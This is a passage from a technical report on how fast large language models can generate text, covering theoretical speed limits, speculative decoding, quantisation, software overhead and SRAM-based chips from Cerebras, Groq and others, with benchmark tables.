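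Erdil compared this square-root law with two sets of measured speeds. For PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, Pope and colleagues at Google had reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. From the smallest model's time, the law predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The fastest company selling access to Llama models on Nvidia chips ran the 8-billion-parameter version at about 400 tokens a second. From that speed, the law predicts 135 tokens a second for the 70-billion version and 56 for the 405-billion version, and Erdil found both consistent with what leading providers achieved in 2024. The fastest provider of the 70-billion version reached about 150, roughly two-thirds of the maximum in his table.

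The agreement is impressive for such a simple equation, but some of it must be luck. The simple model ignores several effects that should slow larger models further, and Erdil suggests that these roughly cancel out. A fuller version uses Nvidia's own figures for the delays, limits how much data chips can exchange per second and includes the time spent reading stored results for long inputs. For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, it gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second on H100s. The best provider was faster than this version allows at the price it charged. Erdil inferred that it must have been using speculative decoding or something similar, but acknowledged that faster code for exchanging data between chips could also explain the gap.

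Comparisons between chips also test the cube-root law. In the fuller version, moving Llama 3 70B from Nvidia's 2017 V100 to the H100 raises the maximum speed by only 45%, from 105 tokens a second to 152, although bandwidth grew almost fourfold. Erdil estimates that, at a fixed cost per token, each new generation of Nvidia chips has brought about 25% more speed. Three more generations at that rate would roughly double speed.

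The simple and fuller versions also differ on the price of speed. In the simple one, running at the maximum speed costs only about three times as much per token as running at the cheapest setting. Erdil says this is unrealistic. The simple version assumes the network can carry any amount of data without taking longer. In reality, the data exchanged grows with the batch, so a provider that wants fast replies has to keep batches small, and then fewer users share the cost of each reading of the weights.

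### Nvidia's estimate of the limits

Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia built LIMINAL, a model that estimates how fast generation could become with current and future hardware (*Efficient LLM Inference*, 2025). Like Erdil, they add the exchange time to the longer of the reading and arithmetic times. But they assume much faster exchanges, taking 0.2 microseconds within small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16, with three exchanges per layer. They based these times on what other fast, specialised hardware had achieved.

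The speeds below are for a single user with an input of about 4,000 tokens, on chips with current memory that reads 4 terabytes a second.

| Chips sharing the model | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 486 | 86 |
| 32 | 1,200 | 290 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 776 |

With an input of 128,000 tokens, the largest model on 128 chips still reaches 743 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues conclude that current memory limits a model of this size to around 750 tokens a second.

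That figure combines the time taken by exchanges between chips with the time taken to read the weights. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and needs three exchanges per layer, so each token requires 378 exchanges, which take 0.57 milliseconds at 1.5 microseconds each. Reading the weights takes about 0.72 milliseconds. Exchanges therefore account for more than 40% of the time, even under LIMINAL's favourable assumptions. If 128 chips could exchange results in 0.2 microseconds, they could generate about 1,260 tokens a second with the same memory.

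Faster memory alone would increase speed by less than it increases bandwidth. One option in the study stacks memory directly on the processor and reads 30 terabytes a second, 7.5 times the current figure. Reading would then take about 0.1 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take 0.57, so the speed would only double, to around 1,500 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues found speeds of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second at the longest inputs across the future designs they considered, including some that keep the whole model in on-chip memory. They say hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second for each user.

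They do not think hardware alone can reach 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed, each token takes 0.1 milliseconds. Even with no time spent reading its weights, Llama 3 405B would have only about a quarter of a microsecond for each exchange between chips. Reaching that speed would require smaller models, shorter inputs, or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel.

For Llama 3 405B, Erdil's fuller model gives a maximum of 122 tokens a second on H100s, even with one-byte weights and speculative decoding, which is less than a sixth of the LIMINAL figure. Some of the gap is due to the faster memory in the Nvidia study, but most is due to the delays. Erdil allows 4 microseconds to start each operation on the chip and at least 6.8 for each exchange. At those rates, 378 exchanges would take 4 milliseconds and keep the model below 250 tokens a second, even without the time needed to read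 weights. His figures are for H100s running Nvidia's standard communication software. LIMINAL leaves out software overhead and assumes that chips always fetch data before they need it, so its speeds are upper limits that a real system would be unlikely to reach.

### The measured price of speed

Recent measurements on GPUs are closer to Erdil's account. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, an August article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, consider a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together read 64 terabytes a second. GLM-5, a Chinese open model with 744 billion parameters, uses only some of them for each token, so at half a byte per parameter the machine must read 21 gigabytes per token for a single reply. This limits it to 3,047 tokens a second. The fastest conventional system in the firm's benchmark of the GLM-5 family reached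 256, even with speculative decoding. Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to latency, mainly the time GPUs spend starting and synchronising thousands of small programs for every token. They add that each generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

They also found that, in one configuration, raising generation speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, a thirtyfold drop. Under Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold increase in speed would cut throughput only about threefold (the square root of ten), leaving each GPU producing around 1,800 tokens a second.

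Benchmark curves are not a clean test of the rule. The rule assumes that an operator who wants more speed will reduce the batch and add chips in fixed proportion, so a tenfold speed-up would need ten times as many chips per copy. The curves join the best settings found at each speed, on whatever machines were available, and much of the change along them can come from reducing the batch alone. If the number of chips stays the same, reducing the batch gives up a lot of throughput for a modest gain in speed, because the chips still have to read the weights for the remaining users. In LIMINAL, for example, 128 chips can generate 776 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3 405B, or 337,000 in total for a large batch in which each user gets 28. Serving only one user makes that user's reply 28 times faster but reduces total output by a factor of more than 400.

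Efficiency falls especially sharply over the last stretch of such a curve. Davies and colleagues found that running Llama 3 70B about 7% slower, at 1,913 tokens a second instead of 2,059, produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The measured loss of efficiency therefore depends heavily on where the curve starts and ends.

Steinhardt's derivation assumes that every request uses the whole of every matrix. Since 2022, many large models, including GLM-5, have been built as mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sections. Generating one user's token requires reading only those few, but a large batch uses nearly all the sections, so the reading time depends on the batch size in a way the derivation does not account for.

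The curve does show what operators had to give up on real hardware, and these complications alone can't explain the difference between a thirtyfold loss and a threefold one. In theory, the delays also account for much of the gap, as the example with Steinhardt's own figure of 1.5 microseconds showed.

### What remains of the 125-times claim

The premise that chips can exchange results in negligible time, however many of them share a model, fails on GPUs. Speed therefore no longer rises as the square of the factor by which throughput falls, and beyond some number of chips, adding more slows generation down. An operator running a large model at 5 times human speed cannot expect to reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much per token. Under Erdil's assumptions, the large models in his table could not reach that speed on any budget.

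Steinhardt's premise that operators can choose how fast to run a model still holds. They can trade throughput for speed within a wide range, though at a worse rate than he supposed. Shan and colleagues point to premium-priced "fast modes" as evidence that customers will pay for the extra speed. Steinhardt's arithmetic for reading and multiplying is also sound, and it explains why the first few chips help so much. By Erdil's equation, four H100s are enough to run Llama 3 70B at twice the median forecast of 42 tokens a second.

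A speed of 1,040 tokens a second may also be possible. LIMINAL estimates that Llama 3 70B could run at twice that speed on current memory if 128 chips could exchange results in 1.5 microseconds. Operators would have to shorten the delays to get there, and software has already removed some of them. In the SemiAnalysis benchmark, a system that runs the whole model as one continuous program generated 494 tokens a second on eight B200s, though for only one user at a time.

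## Speculative decoding and other software methods

When a model generates text for a single user, most of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses that spare capacity to produce several tokens in one pass of the model. A small, fast drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced the method in its current form in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). They borrowed the idea from computer processors, which often start on a task before knowing whether the program will need it. An earlier 2022 paper, *Speculative Decoding*, used the same name for a related technique for tasks such as translation.

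### Drafting, checking and resampling

For each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. Below, *p* is the large model's probability for a token and *q* is the drafter's. One round works as follows.

1. The drafter writes γ tokens, drawing each from its own probabilities.
2. The large model runs one forward pass over the text so far and all the drafted tokens. This gives its own probabilities for every drafted position and for the position after the last one.
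3. The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. It keeps a token if *p* is at least as large as *q*, and otherwise keeps it with probability *p*/*q*.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave too little probability, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities for the final position.

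Each pass of the large model therefore yields at least one token and at most γ + 1.

The resulting text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the large model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, while the drafter gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. The drafter proposes "cat" too often, so the system keeps only 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of those drafts, and "cat" appears half the time. The system keeps every drafted "dog", which accounts for another 20% of cases. In the remaining 30%, it rejects "cat" and always replaces it with "dog", which brings "dog" to 50% as well.

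The same holds for any two sets of probabilities. A token reaches the text as an accepted draft with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*), for a total of *p*. A poor drafter slows the system down but doesn't change the probability of each token in the text.

Real systems depart slightly from this guarantee. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Outputs with drafting sometimes differed from those without it, even when the model always chose its most probable token. But outputs without drafting also differed when the batch size changed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic.

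### How many tokens a pass yields

Let α be the probability that the system keeps a drafted token, and assume it is the same at every position. The average number of tokens per pass is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, each pass yields 3.4 tokens. Drafting also takes time, however. If each draft step takes a fraction *c* of the time of a full pass, a round takes 1 + γ*c* times as long as an ordinary pass, so

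$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{(1-\alpha)(1+\gamma c)}$$

At *c* = 0.05, the speed-up is 3.36/1.2, or about 2.8. The table shows other draft lengths at the same α and *c*. The last column gives the large model's arithmetic per finished token, relative to ordinary generation.

| Drafted tokens (γ) | Tokens per pass | Speed-up | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
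| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, because an early rejection wastes the rest of the draft. At this acceptance rate, even drafts of unlimited length would yield only five tokens per pass. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the chip would otherwise be idle, but adds more once many users share it.

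Leviathan and colleagues showed that a more accurate drafter can give a smaller speedup. They sped up T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on English-to-German translation. A drafter with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made generation 3.4 times faster. One with 800 million parameters raised the rate to 0.82, but each of its steps took 11% as long as a full pass of T5-XXL, so generation was only 1.7 times faster.

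### Drafters in current use

The simplest drafter is a separate small model, which works best when the large model is much slower than the drafter. Liu and colleagues drafted three tokens at a time for Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter model, and each drafting step took about 12.5% as long as a full pass of the large model. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, they used a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, and the figure was an estimated 37.5%. On school mathematics problems, the system kept 75% of drafts for Llama and 81% for Qwen. With those rates as α, the formula predicts speed-ups of 2.0 and 1.4, which fits their finding that Llama gained more.

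On the fastest chips, even a tiny separate model can be too slow at drafting tokens. In tests reported in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a half-billion-parameter model took 7.6 milliseconds to draft six tokens on Nvidia's B300. A full pass of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, takes about 1.9 milliseconds on a comparable Nvidia system. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are developing a chip for drafting, so they have an interest in showing that GPUs do it badly, and they used the serving software without special tuning.

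Many newer drafters reuse work the large model has already done. Before choosing a token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that carries more information about the text to come than the chosen token alone. *SpecForge* (2026) describes EAGLE, a widely used drafter that replaces the separate draft model with a single layer. This layer predicts the next hidden state and converts it into token probabilities. *EAGLE-3* (2025) presents a successor that predicts tokens directly and reached a maximum speed-up of 6.5 times. *P-EAGLE* (2026) gives the usual speed-up from this family as two to three times.

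Developers can also train extra prediction layers as part of the model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. This method is called multi-token prediction. The layers come ready to use, but they may be good at predicting only one token ahead. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, was released with a single prediction layer that has to be reused for later tokens. Liu and colleagues found that, on difficult science questions, its acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first drafted token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third.

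*Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (Galgani, Ji and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a four-layer drafter for each of the company's open Gemma 4 models. The drafter takes the large model's last hidden state as input and reads its KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the prompt itself. On two H100s, drafting raised Gemma 4 31B's speed for one user 3.14-fold, from 73 tokens a second to 230, which is 28 times the human thinking rate.

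Most of these drafters guess one word at a time. *DFlash* (2026) drafts a whole block in a single pass, but it predicts each word independently of the words chosen for the other positions. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by DeepSeek researchers, gives the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem". A block drafter may combine the two into "of problem", and the large model will then reject the second word. DSpark adds a small component that adjusts each guess to the word before it.

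*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a version of DSpark that drafts five tokens at once. DeepSeek trained this version after the main model's initial training, without changing the main model. For DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, it had trained the prediction layer together with the model from the start.

These designs are hard to rank because each team tends to test its own. On Gemma 4 31B, Galgani and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.14 for their drafter, 2.60 for DFlash and 2.10 for EAGLE-3, using publicly available versions of the other two. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) reports 2.59 for its own block drafter on Llama 3 8B and 1.48 for EAGLE-3, with both trained under the same conditions. Block drafting beat EAGLE-3 in both studies, but the speed-up from EAGLE-3 differed widely between them. A single user can reasonably expect a speed-up of two to three, and the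 6.5 reported for EAGLE-3 is exceptional.

### When the gains shrink

Large batches are the main limit on speculative decoding, because other users' requests take up the spare computing capacity it relies on. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) and *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested coding agents (models that write and revise programs over many steps), both found that the speedup fell steeply as batches grew.

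| Test | Large model and drafter | Speed-up for one request | Speed-up for larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with EAGLE | 1.73 | 1.21 at 128 requests |
| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* | Llama with EAGLE-3.1 | 2.05 | 1.12 at 16 |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3 | Over 2.5 | Below 1 above 32 |
| Kimi K3's drafter, reported by Manohararajah and Thangarasa | Kimi K3 with EAGLE-3.1 | 2.15 | 1.51 at 16 |
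| Galgani and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts | 1.34 | 1.55 to 1.71 at 3 or more |

The gain probably disappears faster in some tests than in others largely because the large model has more tokens to check. Liu and colleagues drafted three tokens per request, while the test with 16 requests allowed up to 48 each, or nearly 800 in one pass. In Erdil's formula, arithmetic becomes the limit on an A100 at about 200 tokens. Some drafters propose a tree of alternatives instead of a single continuation. Liu and colleagues found that trees of 21 tokens were slightly faster than a three-token chain for one user, but slower than no drafting by a batch size of 64.

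In a mixture-of-experts model, drafted tokens may need different experts, so checking several at once means reading more weights. With one user, the Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model produced 3.27 tokens per pass but ran only 1.34 times faster, so each round of drafting and checking must have taken about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary pass. In a larger batch, the system has to read most of the experts anyway, so checking the drafts adds less extra reading.

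Unpredictable text also reduces the gain. Manohararajah and Thangarasa used a small Qwen model to draft six tokens at a time for an 80-billion-parameter model in the same family. Each pass yielded 4.45 tokens on school mathematics and 2.76 on general chat. A higher temperature also makes text harder to guess, because the model chooses unlikely tokens more often. When Leviathan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the speed-up on translation fell from 3.4 to 2.6. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes practical experience with reinforcement learning, reports that the same change reduced the speed-up only from 1.27 to 1.18.

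Some text is so repetitive that a system can draft by copying. An n-gram drafter looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes the tokens that followed it. This takes very little computation. Copying is usually less effective than using a trained drafter, but it suits code editing, where the output often consists mostly of code the user supplied. Liu and colleagues found that copying was up to twice as fast as EAGLE or EAGLE-3 when the prompt and output overlapped heavily.

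The effect of long contexts depends on the drafter. A separate model needs its own cache, which grows with every token. Adding a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter to Qwen3-8B increased the cache from 144 to 256 kibibytes per token. EAGLE-3's predictions also get worse in long contexts, a problem that EAGLE-3.1 is meant to reduce. But EAGLE-3 still made Qwen3-8B 1.64 to 1.80 times faster when the model reasoned at length through hard mathematics and science questions. Acceptance generally rose as the replies went on, probably because the model kept repeating the same equations and phrases.

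Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can make generation up to twice as fast at a fixed cost per token. Drafting spreads the time spent reading weights and communicating between chips over several tokens. It does not reduce the arithmetic or the amount of data the chips exchange.

DeepSeek found a similar gain in its live service. DSpark generated text for each user 60% to 85% faster with V4-Flash and 57% to 78% faster with V4-Pro, at the same total throughput. When the system is busy, the scheduler checks fewer drafted tokens, favoring those most likely to be accepted. The system DeepSeek used for comparison already drafted one token at a time. If that made it 25% faster, V4-Flash with DSpark was at least twice as fast as with no drafting.

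### Diffusion language models

DFlash's drafter is a diffusion language model, a type that can also write replies on its own. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with a block of blanks, predicts all of them at once and refines its predictions over further passes. If it fills 32 blanks in eight passes, it averages four tokens per pass.

Using fewer passes speeds up the model but makes clashes like "of problem" more likely, because the model chooses more words before their neighbours are fixed. Each pass may also take longer than an ordinary model's, since it processes a whole block. The number of tokens per pass is therefore a poor measure of speed or quality by itself.

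*DFlash* uses diffusion only for drafting because diffusion's lower quality has limited its use for whole replies. The drafter can use very few passes, since a large model will catch its mistakes. In Google's test, Gemma 4 31B generated 190 tokens a second this way, with no loss of quality. A diffusion model writing alone could be faster because it needs no second model to check its work, but comparing their speeds would be fair only if its answers were equally good.

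### Lower-precision weights

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 should make reading the parameters four times faster. Unlike speculative decoding, quantisation changes the model's predictions because it rounds the parameters, so developers have to check whether the quality is still good enough.

The actual speed-up depends heavily on the software that unpacks the smaller numbers. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (May 2026), Chen ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Nvidia's L4, which has less than a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth.

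| Weights and software | Milliseconds per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62.3 | 1 |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 59.4 | 1.05 |
| 4-bit, AWQ with Marlin | 45.2 | 1.38 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ with ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 | 3.59 |

All three methods shrink the weights by about the same amount, but only one came close to the fourfold gain. The L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token, only about one and a half times the 11.8 milliseconds of Chen's best 16-bit result on an H100.

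Large models also ran faster with fewer bits per weight in recent benchmarks. For GLM-5.1 on conventional software with short inputs, Shan and colleagues report best speeds of 136 tokens a second with 8-bit weights and 256 with 4-bit weights. With longer inputs, the best speeds were 114 and 181. Some of these results come from different machines, so the differences are only a rough guide to how much speed quantisation adds.

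### Separate machines for input and generation

When the same chips process prompts and generate replies, a long prompt from one user can delay replies to other users. Operators can avoid this by processing prompts on one group of machines and generating replies on another. They can then choose batch sizes and software separately for each job.

The first group has to send its KV cache to the second. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kibibytes per token, so the cache for an 8,000-token prompt is 2.6 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take about 50 milliseconds. This may delay the start of the reply, but once generation begins, other users' prompts no longer interrupt it.

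Separating prompt processing from text generation keeps speeds steady on a busy service and makes specialised software practical, but it does not raise the top speed of a single reply on an otherwise idle machine. Shan and colleagues describe a setup in which one group of machines processes everyone's prompts, then sends urgent requests to fast generation machines and the rest to cheaper, shared ones.

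### Launching many small programs

A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs called kernels. Each one starts, reads its inputs, does its share of the work and saves the result for the next. Starting kernels and passing results between them takes little time compared with the work itself when batches are large, but for a single reply it can take longer than reading the weights.

Chen measured the effect on the same Qwen model with 16-bit weights and one request at a time. At its published bandwidth, an H100 could read the data for each token in 3.9 milliseconds, but generating the token took 14.8. The H100 ran at 27% of the speed its bandwidth allows, and the much slower L4 at 81%.

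To test whether launching kernels was responsible, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it without the main processor launching each one. This made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster. Chen takes the difference as evidence that launch overhead explains the H100's gap, but it can explain only part of it, because the H100 still reached only a third of its theoretical speed with CUDA Graphs. The remaining delay presumably includes the time each kernel takes to start and finish on the chip, which CUDA Graphs does not remove. Chen used a general-purpose machine-learning library, whereas production systems usually use CUDA Graphs already.

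Manohararajah and Thangarasa found a similar minimum time per token with vLLM. They attribute more than a millisecond of every token's time on a B300 to software and the programmable parts of the chip, no matter how small the model is. That overhead would limit a system without drafting to under 1,000 tokens a second, below Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed.

TileRT, mentioned in the previous section, goes further than CUDA Graphs by compiling the whole generation process into a single kernel that stays on the GPU until the reply is finished. Different parts of each chip fetch data, multiply and communicate at the same time, and intermediate results stay on the chip where possible. TileRT can also assign different jobs to different chips. For GLM-5.1, one chip works out which earlier tokens are relevant, and the other seven use those tokens in the main attention calculation.

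Shan and colleagues tested it on GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 with eight B200s.

| Input and output length | TileRT, 8-bit weights | Best conventional system | Best conventional system with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens each | 494 tokens a second | 256 | 136 |
| About 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 340 tokens a second | 181 | 114 |

TileRT's two speeds are about 59 and 41 times the human thinking rate, but far below the B200s' bandwidth limit of about 3,000 tokens a second. That limit assumes 4-bit weights, which TileRT did not support. At 8 bits, the machine has to read 42 gigabytes per token, which halves the limit to about 1,500 tokens a second, three times TileRT's best result.

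TileRT achieves this speed by serving one request at a time. With the longer inputs, a conventional system serving twelve users at 154 tokens a second each processed about 240 tokens a second per chip, compared with TileRT's 160. TileRT also needs substantial new engineering for each model design, and so far supports only a few. Even so, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, already use it for premium fast versions of their models.

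### Which gains multiply

The time per token is roughly the duration of a pass divided by the number of tokens it produces. Quantisation and lower overhead shorten the pass, while speculative decoding increases the number of tokens per pass, so their speed-ups roughly multiply.

Combining quantisation with lower overhead can speed up a model by more than the product of their separate speedups. Of the 14.8 milliseconds in Chen's H100 test, reading the weights at full bandwidth would take 3.9, leaving 10.9 for everything else. If the two times add up, cutting the weights to a quarter of their size would make the model 1.25 times faster, and halving the other delays would make it 1.6 times faster. Doing both would make it 2.3 times faster, compared with a product of 2.0. The combined gain is larger because shortening one part of the time makes the other part a larger share of what remains.

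Speculative decoding gives a smaller speed-up when the large model's pass is faster, because drafting then takes up a larger share of each round. In the earlier example, each draft step took 5% of a full pass and the speed-up was 2.8. If engineers make the large model three times faster without improving the drafter, each draft step takes 15% of a pass and the speed-up from drafting falls to 2.1. The whole system then becomes 2.25 times faster instead of three.

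Drafting and batching use the same spare arithmetic capacity, so an operator can't combine the best speed-up measured for one user with the low cost per token of a large batch. The gains from different drafting methods also overlap, because a second correct guess at the same token saves no more time. A system can still choose the better method for each part of a text. Liu and colleagues calculated that perfect switching between EAGLE and copying, with no wasted drafts, could make generation up to 4.9 times faster than without drafting.

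Published speed-ups often include some of these gains already. The system that TileRT surpassed, which ran at 181 tokens a second, already used both 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction, so the full gains from those methods cannot be added on top.

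## Chips built for fast generation

A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor and must fetch them for every forward pass. Cerebras, Groq and a few other companies make chips that hold the weights in SRAM, a fast memory on the same chip as the arithmetic units. GPUs also have SRAM, but far too little to hold a large model. Keeping the weights on the chip also saves energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that fetching a number from separate memory takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as a calculation with it.

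### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras leaves a square of 84 copies in one piece and runs wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut. The current version, the WSE-3, is about 21.5 centimetres on a side and has 900,000 small processors. According to Cerebras (2026), it has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second. At that rate, reading all 44 gigabytes takes 2.1 microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes.

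The wafer's total memory bandwidth comes from 900,000 cores, each reading its own 49 kilobytes of memory at about 23 gigabytes a second. The weights therefore have to stay in the memory of the cores that use them, and the intermediate results for each token travel from core to core.

This removes the usual reason for batching. By Erdil's formula, an A100 needs about 200 requests in a batch before arithmetic takes as long as fetching. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an article for SemiAnalysis, put the WSE-3's arithmetic speed at 15.6 thousand trillion operations a second. (Cerebras advertises 125, on the assumption that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because they involve a zero.) With two-byte weights, the two times are equal at

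$$b = \frac{pC}{2B} = \frac{2 \times 15.6}{2 \times 21} \approx 0.74$$

In theory, then, a single user is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

On Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic are both so fast that neither limits the speed. Cerebras spreads Llama 3 70B over four wafers, which work in turn. For each token, they would need 6.7 microseconds to read the two-byte weights and 9 microseconds for the arithmetic. If the two overlapped, the wafers could generate more than 100,000 tokens a second. In August 2024, Cerebras offered a model of this size at 450 tokens a second, or 2.2 milliseconds per token. More than 99% of that time went on something else, presumably moving results between cores and starting each step.

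### Dividing a model by layers

A WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes a second with the outside, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU can exchange with other GPUs. This is too slow to stream in weights during generation. It also rules out dividing each matrix among several wafers, because they would have to exchange large amounts of data in every layer. Cerebras instead gives each wafer consecutive whole layers. When a wafer has finished its layers, it passes the token's hidden state to the next wafer.

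For Llama 3 70B, the hidden state is 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, which takes about a tenth of a microsecond to send between wafers. Each transfer also has a fixed delay of 5 microseconds, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026). But a token moves between wafers only a few times, whereas GPUs that split every matrix of this model between them need four exchanges in each of its 80 layers. The cores on a wafer still have to combine their results within every layer, but they do so over short wires in the silicon.

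Splitting a model's layers across wafers lets a larger model fit but does not speed up a reply. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least 12 wafers. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras uses about 20 wafers and keeps all the experts of a layer on the same one. Twenty transfers between wafers, at 5 microseconds each, add only 0.1 milliseconds to a pass.

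While one wafer processes a user's token, the other 19 can process tokens for other users. Each user can still receive tokens at nearly full speed. But keeping all 20 wafers busy takes at least 20 requests in progress, and their KV caches must fit in the same small memory as the weights.

### Groq, SambaNova and Taalas

Groq also relies on SRAM but uses many small chips. Each of its current chips holds 500 megabytes, so it takes 88 of them to match one wafer and at least 1,000 to hold Kimi K2.6. Groq's compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, schedules each calculation and data transfer in advance, so the chips spend less time checking whether their neighbours are ready. Each chip's external connections can also carry 1,200 gigabytes a second, eight times as much as those of an entire WSE-3.

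In December 2025, Nvidia made a deal worth about $20 billion for Groq's technology and staff. It now offers Groq's chips to work alongside its GPUs. The GPUs store the KV caches and compute attention, the part of each layer that uses earlier tokens. The Groq chips compute the rest of the layer using weights stored in their SRAM. This eases the shortage of memory, but the two kinds of chip have to exchange results in every layer.

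SambaNova combines three tiers of memory: SRAM on the chip, the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that GPUs use, and the slower, cheaper DDR memory found in ordinary computers. Shan and colleagues explain that its chips can be reconfigured to match the sequence of operations in a model. Results can then flow from one operation to the next without the trips to outside memory that a GPU makes between kernels. A model too big for the SRAM still has to fetch weights from HBM, so memory limits speed again, but the model needs far fewer chips than it would with SRAM alone.

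The start-up Taalas wires a model's weights permanently into the silicon, so its chips don't have to fetch them from memory. The chips still need rewritable memory for the KV cache, which differs for every request. Each chip can run only the model it was made for, so the approach suits a model in steady use for years better than a frontier model that its developer replaces within months.

### Speeds on special hardware

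The early speed records came from the chip companies. A Groq chatbot drew wide attention in February 2024 by generating 500 tokens a second, and by October Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras had all passed 1,000, according to Fortune (2024). Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, repeated Cerebras's figures for two Llama models and got a reply at 1,833 tokens a second from the company's demo.

The most useful later figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. It measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras in May 2026. A year earlier, it had measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on both Cerebras and Nvidia chips, and Cerebras published those results in a press release. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* gives a speed for a smaller OpenAI coding model. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives the two figures from October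 2026, which are the least certain in the table.

| Date | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second | Human multiple | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Cerebras | 1,800 | 216 | Cerebras |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Cerebras | 450 | 54 | Cerebras |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Cerebras | 2,522 | 303 | Artificial Analysis |
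| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 1,038 | 125 | Artificial Analysis |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, undisclosed | Cerebras | Over 1,000 | Over 120 | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | 118 | Artificial Analysis |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, undisclosed | Cerebras | Up to 750 | 90 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, undisclosed | Not stated | Up to 300 | 36 | OpenAI |
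| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, undisclosed | Not stated | Up to 350 | 42 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Groq | Up to 3,431 | 412 | Unclear, reported by Hart |
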